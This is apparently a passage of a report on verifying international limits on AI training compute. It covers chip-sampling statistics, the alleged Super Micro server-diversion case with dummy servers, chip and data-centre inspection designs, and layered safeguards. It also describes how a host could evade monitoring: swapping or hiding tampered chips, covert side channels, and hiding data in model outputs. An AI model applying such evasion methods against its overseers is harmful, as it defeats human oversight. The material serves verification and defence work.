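Let *f* be the share of chips that the state has altered, and *d* the probability that the test recognises an altered chip. One random check exposes the tampering with probability *fd* and misses it with probability 1 − *fd*. If the checks are independent, *n* of them all miss with probability (1 − *fd*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

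For a 95% chance, inspectors need about 3/(*fd*) checks. The exact numbers are:

| Share of chips altered | Chance that the test recognises one | Checks needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5,990 |

A test that recognises half of the altered chips needs twice as many checks as a perfect one. It could still be the better choice if it took a tenth of the time.

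That only works if the test misses tampered chips by chance, for example because some pictures are blurred. A test might instead always detect one method of tampering and never detect another. If inspectors think the state is equally likely to have used either method, 598 checks give them about a 50% chance of catching the tampering, and 60,000 checks would do no better. Adding a different kind of test would help more than repeating the first.

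Tests can also raise false alarms. A test that wrongly flags one genuine chip in a thousand would raise about three false alarms in 2,995 checks. If the state had altered one chip in a thousand, inspectors would also find about three altered chips, making about six alarms in total. But an honest state would produce six or more alarms about 8% of the time.

No government could base an accusation on the first test alone, so inspectors need a second test for the chips that fail it. If the second test also wrongly flags one genuine chip in a thousand, for reasons unrelated to the first test's errors, the chance that it would confirm any of the three false alarms is about 0.3%. Few chips would need the second test, so it could be slow and expensive.

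### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

The IAEA starts from the amount of material that matters. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, roughly what a state might need for one bomb after manufacturing losses. The agency works out how many containers a state would have to tamper with to divert that much, and then calculates the sample size with the formula

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of containers, *D* is the number the state would have to tamper with, and *β* is the agency's accepted risk of missing all of them. If a store has 200 containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium, a state would have to empty four. To keep the risk of missing all four to 10%, inspectors would need to check 88 containers.

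For governed chips, *D* would be the number of chips that a forbidden project needs. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips. The larger a state's stock, the more chips inspectors would need to check to find a project of that size. For a 95% chance of catching a state that had altered about 2,000 chips, they would need to check 60 in a building of 40,000, or 1,497 in a national stock of one million.

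The IAEA also distinguishes between containers missing most of their material, part of it, or only a little. Quick measurements can find an empty container, but finding small discrepancies requires more precise measurements, which inspectors make on fewer items. A dummy chip is like an empty container, while a working accelerator with one disconnected wire is more like a container missing a few grams, because almost everything about it is normal.

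### Sampling for a forbidden training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes applying random sampling to AI training. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. Inspectors later collect the snapshots from a sample of chips, and the developer has to show which declared training run produced them. An inspection can therefore reveal a forbidden run after it has finished.

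Shavit assumes a covert adversary, for whom being caught even once would outweigh the gains from cheating, and calculates how many chips inspectors would have to sample each year to make that likely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates logging model weights on chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away. It suggests that a chip could store just a short hash of the weights, and that logging is probably worth trying even on existing chips.

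A cheating state can make detection harder by using fewer chips for longer. Training V3 took about 112,000 chip-days, which is equivalent to 2,000 chips for 56 days or 307 chips for a year. In a stock of one million, inspectors would need to check about 9,700 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one of the 307, over six times as many as if the state used 2,000. But the state would have to wait a year for its model, and its rivals might have much better ones by then.

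The timing of the checks matters too. If inspectors spread 1,497 checks evenly over a year, they would make only about 230 during a 56-day training run, which gives a 37% chance of catching the run before it ends. Later checks could still find saved snapshots or altered chips. To raise the chance of catching the run in progress to 95%, inspectors would need to check about 27 chips a day.

None of this helps with chips that the inspectors do not know about. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers could avoid registration and monitoring by training a leading model across scattered groups of chips. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones. To find the hidden ones, they suggest tracking who has had each chip since manufacture and using satellite images, financial audits and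 intelligence work.

### How a host can spoil the sample

If the host chooses which chips to present, it will present ones it hasn't tampered with, and the formula will no longer give the chance of catching tampering. The inspectors should choose from a list that the host can no longer change. To show that nobody rigged the selection, each side can pick a secret number and give the other side a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which chips the inspectors check.

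The host still knows which chips it has altered. If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 299 would include only about three of them, and the host could avoid detection by repairing or replacing those three before the inspectors reached them. It could also report them as broken, since three more faults would look normal in a large data centre.

Inspectors can make it much harder for the host to hide tampered chips by freezing the list of chips under repair before they draw the sample to check. After that, any chip the host could not produce would count as a failed check until the host handed over its remains. Inspectors could also stand beside the rack and name one chip at a time, which would give the host a few minutes to act instead of days.

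A host may stop inspectors before they can examine the hardware. In June 1991, Iraqi guards kept nuclear inspectors out of a site near Fallujah while trucks drove away with equipment for enriching uranium. The inspectors managed to photograph the convoy, which was itself strong evidence. Racks of accelerators would be harder to move quickly, but a host might only need to hide three trays. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, a state normally gets 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where inspectors are already working. Even two hours might be enough to replace three trays.

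A state with several data centres could also move the same untampered chips from one to another ahead of the inspectors. Reading each chip's digital identity would expose this, because the register lists where each chip should be. Visiting the sites simultaneously and sealing the trays between visits would also help.

The host might also bribe inspectors. If there is a 10% chance that it has bribed an inspector, the chance of detection cannot exceed 90%, however many chips that inspector examines. With two inspectors, chosen at random from different countries, the chance that both had taken bribes would be 1% if the risks were independent.

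### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges accusing three people of conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. All three were linked to Super Micro, a California company that builds servers with NVIDIA chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

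The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming they were for its own use. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. About $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The manufacturer's compliance staff held some shipments and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, recounts claims that Chang helped control the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as though the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

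Prosecutors say the group set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas, where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. Some were in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Before the US Commerce Department made its own check that December, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything. Surveillance cameras filmed them. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

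Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and that Chang had not appeared in court. Liaw's trial was postponed from November to March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

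On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment in the case that adds a third current defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. It alleges that the group diverted servers partly on behalf of a company called Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). In August, Taiwan had indicted nine people over allegedly forged export documents, reportedly including a senior manager at NVIDIA and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica.

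If the allegations are true, checking more servers would not have helped. An inspector who only compares serial numbers on stickers has almost no chance of recognising a replica with the right sticker, and if *d* is zero, the formula gives a zero chance of detection for any number of checks. If every server in a warehouse is a dummy, *f* is 1 and one good test on one server is enough.

Switching on one server would have exposed the dummies, because they did not work. Shavit proposes that inspectors read a serial number burned into each chip, and a replica without a working chip would have no number to read. A warehouse may not have enough power to run an AI server at full load, but reading a chip's serial number takes far less power. The inspectors could also choose a server and take it somewhere with enough power.

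Remote location checks of the kind in the Chip Security Act might not have been enough on their own. The buyer was supposedly keeping the servers in storage, and a boxed chip cannot respond to a signal sent over the internet. Regulators would need a rule requiring inspectors to visit any chip that has not responded for too long and switch it on.

### What inspectors can test on site

A state would probably make better dummies. It could put a cheap working GPU in each server and program it to report the serial number of an expensive one. Inspectors therefore need several tests, because each leaves something that could still pass:

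| Test | What it can expose | What could still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count chips and read labels | Missing chips | Dummies with genuine labels |
| Send a random challenge for the chip to sign | Dummies and relabelled chips | A fake with a stolen key, or one that relays the challenge to a real chip |
| Disconnect the network and time a heavy calculation | Relays, and cheap chips with stolen keys | A genuine chip with disabled controls |
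| Copy the stored firmware with the inspectors' own reader | Altered firmware | Firmware that the host restored before the visit |
| Let the licence run out | A chip that keeps working without one | A chip whose controls the host can switch back on |
| X-ray the board and package | Added parts and wires | Cuts inside the die |

The licence test is the most direct. An inspector could load a one-minute licence, give the chip some work and see whether it stops when the licence expires. If a laboratory had cut the wire that carries the halt order, the chip would keep running. To pass, the laboratory would need a change it could turn on and off, which is harder to make than cutting a wire. A hidden trigger built in at the factory would also let the chip behave properly during the test.

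If all these tests took half an hour per chip, four inspectors could check 299 chips in about a working week. They would have to bring their own test computer, since the host could program its servers to show them what they expected to see. The host also controls the power supply and cooling in its own building. Shavit also allows for inspections at a neutral site, where the inspectors could control both. But the host would lose the use of its chips for longer and would worry about what else the inspectors might do to them.

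### Tests that destroy the chip

Finding a fine cut inside a die requires a laboratory. Engineers can strip the chip and compare it with the approved layout, as they would when looking for a trojan, or with an untouched chip from the same production run. Either comparison might reveal cut wires, deposited metal or antifuses the owner has blown.

Imaging a whole accelerator could take years, but inspectors could concentrate on the parts a cheat would have to change. If the licence check and root of trust occupied five square millimetres, one microscope working at the speed of the 2023 trojan test could image them in about eight days. The same area on a modern chip would take longer because its features are smaller.

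Petrie's distributed locks could make this search easier. With a single lock, inspectors would have to find one particular cut. Spreading 10,000 locks evenly over an 800-square-millimetre die would put about 12 in each square millimetre. If a laboratory had disabled them all with an ion beam, inspectors could expect to find several edits in almost any small patch they examined.

Some attacks that use only software also leave physical traces. Shen and Qin permanently changed an AMD Milan processor's fuses when they added their own key's fingerprint, and an inspector who could read the fuses could find the extra entry. Other software attacks disappear when the power goes off, so an inspector could not find them afterward with a microscope.

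At $30,000 a chip, destroying 59 chips would cost about $1.8 million, and destroying 2,995 would cost about $90 million. Examining 59 would be enough to catch a state that had altered 2,000 of the 40,000 chips in a building, if the laboratory always recognised the changes. Inspectors should therefore send the laboratory a few randomly chosen chips as well as those that fail on site, because the most careful tampering would pass every on-site test.

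The host may dispute the result and claim that the inspectors altered the chip themselves. Chemical weapons inspectors can divide a sample between laboratories, but a second laboratory cannot repeat the work on a chip that the first has stripped. Both sides should therefore watch the chip from the moment it leaves the rack and keep their own copies of every image. If the first chip looks altered, the inspectors should keep the next suspicious one intact until both sides agree on who will open it.

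## Can the system be built so that no single safeguard has to hold?

Suppose three safeguards each miss 20% of violations. If they fail independently, a violation gets past all three 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If one cause, such as a corrupt team that maintains every device, defeats all three, the miss rate could stay as high as 20%.

Most real systems would fall in between. Suppose one cause defeats all three safeguards in 5% of violations, and their other misses are independent. Each safeguard still misses 20%, but together they miss about 5.4%. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same miss rate and the same weakness only lowers this to 5.1%. Adding a much worse one, which misses 80% of violations but for unrelated reasons, lowers it to 4.3%. What each design relies on therefore matters a great deal.

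### A sealed chip with outside checks

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes relying mainly on hardware. Its strongest design puts a monitoring processor, called an interlock, on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. The interlock can read this traffic, encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure and control which other accelerators can decrypt it. Nobody has to trust the accelerator's internals, so the design is easier to adapt to new chips.

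The interlock, its keys and the factory that makes it have to be trustworthy. The enclosure also has to keep the owner out, because an owner who got through it could wire around the interlock. The proposal therefore adds random inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers to catch a state that opens many enclosures.

Inspectors would need access to the factory and occasional access to the chips, but they would not have to be stationed permanently at the data centre. If a state expelled the inspectors, the chips could keep blocking forbidden work as long as their enclosures stayed intact. But states can probably break today's best enclosures, and Ansari judges that using an accelerator's own protected area to prove what it has computed still needs research before regulators could depend on it.

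### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

Inspectors could instead treat the AI chips as untrustworthy and watch the cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper published at Oxford, propose a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world:

1. The gateway rewrites the parts of each message where the host could hide information, such as spare fields in its header. It also sends messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a code.
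2. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends the inspectors only the hashes. The host keeps the full data.
3. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes. The host must produce data that match them and show which declared work the data came from.

The host cannot invent an innocent record afterwards, because it would not match the hash. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A simple glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives both sides the same light signal, so the host can confirm that only correct hashes reach the inspectors.

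The gateway does not stop forbidden work inside the building. It is supposed to stop the host from secretly getting the results out, and the biggest gap is in the AI models' own answers. Small rounding differences mean that inspectors who rerun a model may not get exactly the same answer, so they have to tolerate some variation. The host could use that variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the host could leak

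200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

In the worst case, where every GPU is fully busy and the host controls all the answers, that is enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. A host that faked hardware failures at chosen moments could send only about a kilobit a day.

The remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that the host could do this by recording its hardware, its software, the model's weights, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together, which is the only item that changes from moment to moment.

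No one has yet built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits. But other researchers have already rewritten messages at the higher speed, and a small team might need only a few months to build a demonstration.

### An audit without a shared chip

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an inspection system based on such recordings. Chips in groups of a few hundred accelerators could exchange data freely within their group, while recorders around each group would capture everything entering or leaving it.

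For an audit, the host would feed the requested data into a sealed room in its own building. The room would contain at least three computers, including one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each would rerun the recorded work and check it against the rules. A result would leave the room only if all the computers agreed, and it would normally be a few hashes.

Any processor fast enough to rerun a large AI model is too complex to trust fully. Each party would therefore use a small, simple device to manage a fast, untrusted accelerator. The simple device would give the accelerator the inputs but withhold the host's claimed answer. A corrupted accelerator could not copy an answer it had never received, so it would have to do the calculation.

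This design avoids the problem of building electronics that both sides can trust. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics for inspecting nuclear warheads, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The design also makes sabotage harder. Inspectors would notice if their recorders stopped working, so the host would have to make the recorders produce false hashes that could pass a later audit.

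The system would require far more physical access. Guards, cameras or sensors would have to constantly monitor who entered the data centre, which devices they touched, the recorders' cables and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the splitters and seals. The system therefore relies on trust in the people and equipment watching the building, rather than trust in a chip. The draft leaves several practical questions open, including how to securely install and power the recorders.

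### Ways around the cables

A host could also send data out without using the recorded cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) reviews ways to do this. In one experiment, researchers used ordinary memory chips as a radio transmitter and sent 100,000 bits a second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. In another, sound carried 17 million bits a second through 63.5 millimetres of steel. Power cables and cooling water can carry signals too.

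MIRI proposes metal enclosures around groups of eight racks, filters on the power cables, sensors, surprise inspections, and unpredictable radio noise to drown out hidden signals. It estimates, from a three-week study, that the parts would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. It is unclear whether even a destructive search would find the best-hidden transmitters.

The aim is to limit leaks to a few kilobits a second, because stopping them completely would be much more expensive. At five kilobits a second, exporting a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years.

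That limit works well against a state that wants to take a secretly trained model out of the building, but less well against one that leaves the model there and only wants its answers. Five kilobits a second is 54 megabytes a day, roughly the plain text of 50 long novels, and a few pages might be enough to describe a weapon or a flaw in an enemy's software.

Inspectors therefore also need to account for how the chips spend their time. One way is to compare the chips' power use with the declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on NVIDIA A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. With power readings alone, a host could hide extra work equal to at least 41% of the declared capacity, and in the worst case the readings could not rule out 116%. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose the strictest limits, the figure fell to 5.9%.

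Even 5.9% of a big data centre's computing power is a lot. If the result held for 40,000 GPUs, the host could hide the equivalent of about 2,360 of them, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3. But combining thousands of small slices of computing time into one training run would be awkward, and would create traffic between the chips that recorders inside the cluster might detect.

Inspectors could also overwrite the memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and then demand samples of that data at unpredictable moments. This would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its solid-state drives. The host might still fetch the samples from another machine, and no one has demonstrated that response times can reveal which server's memory an answer came from.

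### Guards who work for the host

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centres designed to protect AI models from the most capable foreign governments. They would run trained models on fixed software, in a system divided into strictly separated parts. Some parts would be connected by data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components behaved as specified. RAND thinks such centres could be built now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response, where users can accept limited connections and restricted access.

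A government could have good reason to build one, but it would not restrain that government, because the government would employ the guards. The same techniques would be more useful for a treaty if they were applied to the small audit room and each side guarded the room against the other.

| Design | What has to hold | Access inspectors need | If the state expels them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed chips | Enclosure, monitoring processor, keys | Factory, plus occasional visits | Chips can refuse forbidden work until the state breaks them |
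| Recording and audit | Perimeter, splitters, the inspectors' own computers | Constant monitoring of the building | Monitoring ends and the chips keep working |
| Secure inference data centre | Building, guards, verified components | None; the host runs it | It never restrained the host |

### Which safeguards fail together

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features on the chip, network taps like the recorders above, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work.

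Some of these layers are more likely to fail together than others. Taps and power sensors measure different things, but both sit in the host's building, so a corrupt guard team could let the host tamper with both. Chip features depend less on the guards and more on the designer and the factory. Whistleblower programmes and interviews can both fail if the state confines the secret to a few loyal people. Intelligence agencies can work without the host's permission, though strict secrecy makes their job harder too. A treaty would probably gain more from one strong safeguard on the chip, one in the building and one that relies on people than from three kinds of sensor in the same rack.

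Safeguards that rely on people can also expose attacks on the technical safeguards, since a state needs staff to find flaws, alter chips or swap parts. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them would. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%. A state could choose 30 people who were unlikely to reveal the violation, and it would need fewer people if AI took over engineering work.

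All six layers also have to cover undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state will choose the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors caught 99.2% of violations in declared data centres but only half of those in secret ones, the state would build a secret one and have an even chance of escaping detection. Chips that block forbidden work would help in secret data centres, but inspectors would first have to trace the factories that made them and the older chips without such controls.

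A secret site might be too small to do everything a state wanted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects inspectors to know about the large clusters and to miss some small ones. Cheaters would still want to use the monitored clusters, because those would have most of the computing power.

### The case against more layers

The best argument for using several layers of safeguards is that a covert adversary has to get past all of them every time, and fails if it is caught once. It can practice on copies of the equipment, but a mistake on the real system could expose it.

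The best argument against layered safeguards is that honest states would bear their cost every day. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* guesses that developers might tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong political support. Several layers could quickly reach the lower limits, even if each added little. Baker and colleagues add that a small margin of error might require making and installing a tap or sensor for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices.

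Each device could also be used to spy on the host. In the audit room, the inspectors' computers would handle the host's model weights and customers' data, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. Guards and interviews expose other secrets.

More layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer raised a false alarm about an honest state in 5% of years, three independent layers would produce at least one in 14% of years, and six would do so in 26%. Acting only when at least two of three layers raised an alarm would reduce false alarms from 14% of years to 0.7%. But if each layer missed 20% of violations, this rule would also raise the share that went unpunished from 0.8% to 10.4%. It seems better to investigate when any one layer raises an alarm and to require much stronger evidence for a penalty.

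### After an alarm

Some audit failures are easier to interpret than others. In the low-trust audit, a host that cannot produce data matching a recorded hash has failed. If the rerun gives a different answer, the host may have lied or the equipment may have had a technical fault. If the audit computers' outputs differ, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins. A compromised computer could leak information one bit at a time by causing faults, so the parties need to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

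*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then conducting a focused investigation, then moving to more intrusive checks. For a governed chip, the inspectors would run their second test and examine other chips from the same rack or production batch.

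If the suspicion remained, the authority could stop renewing licences for the affected chips. Suspending one 72-GPU rack would idle less than 0.2% of a 40,000-GPU building, so the authority could reasonably do this on fairly weak evidence. Suspending the whole building should require approval from several parties, because otherwise a rival could shut it down with a false alarm. Designs without licences need another way to pause the chips. As a last resort, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that states power their chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it, although they would lose the income from running existing models.

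Confirmed tampering with one chip means replacing that chip and destroying or sealing the old one. A class break is much worse because it makes every chip of that design suspect. At Baker and colleagues' figure of $30,000 each, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. A broken tap or sensor is much cheaper to replace, which is a strong reason to keep some safeguards off the chip.

The host may still deny everything, or blame a company that rented the chips. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts to settle such disputes, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 for their arms-control agreements. The commission would need deadlines. If the explanation, the inspection, the second test and the commission's decision took two weeks each, the dispute would last 56 days, as long as V3's training run, so the suspect chips should stay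 switched off until the dispute ends.
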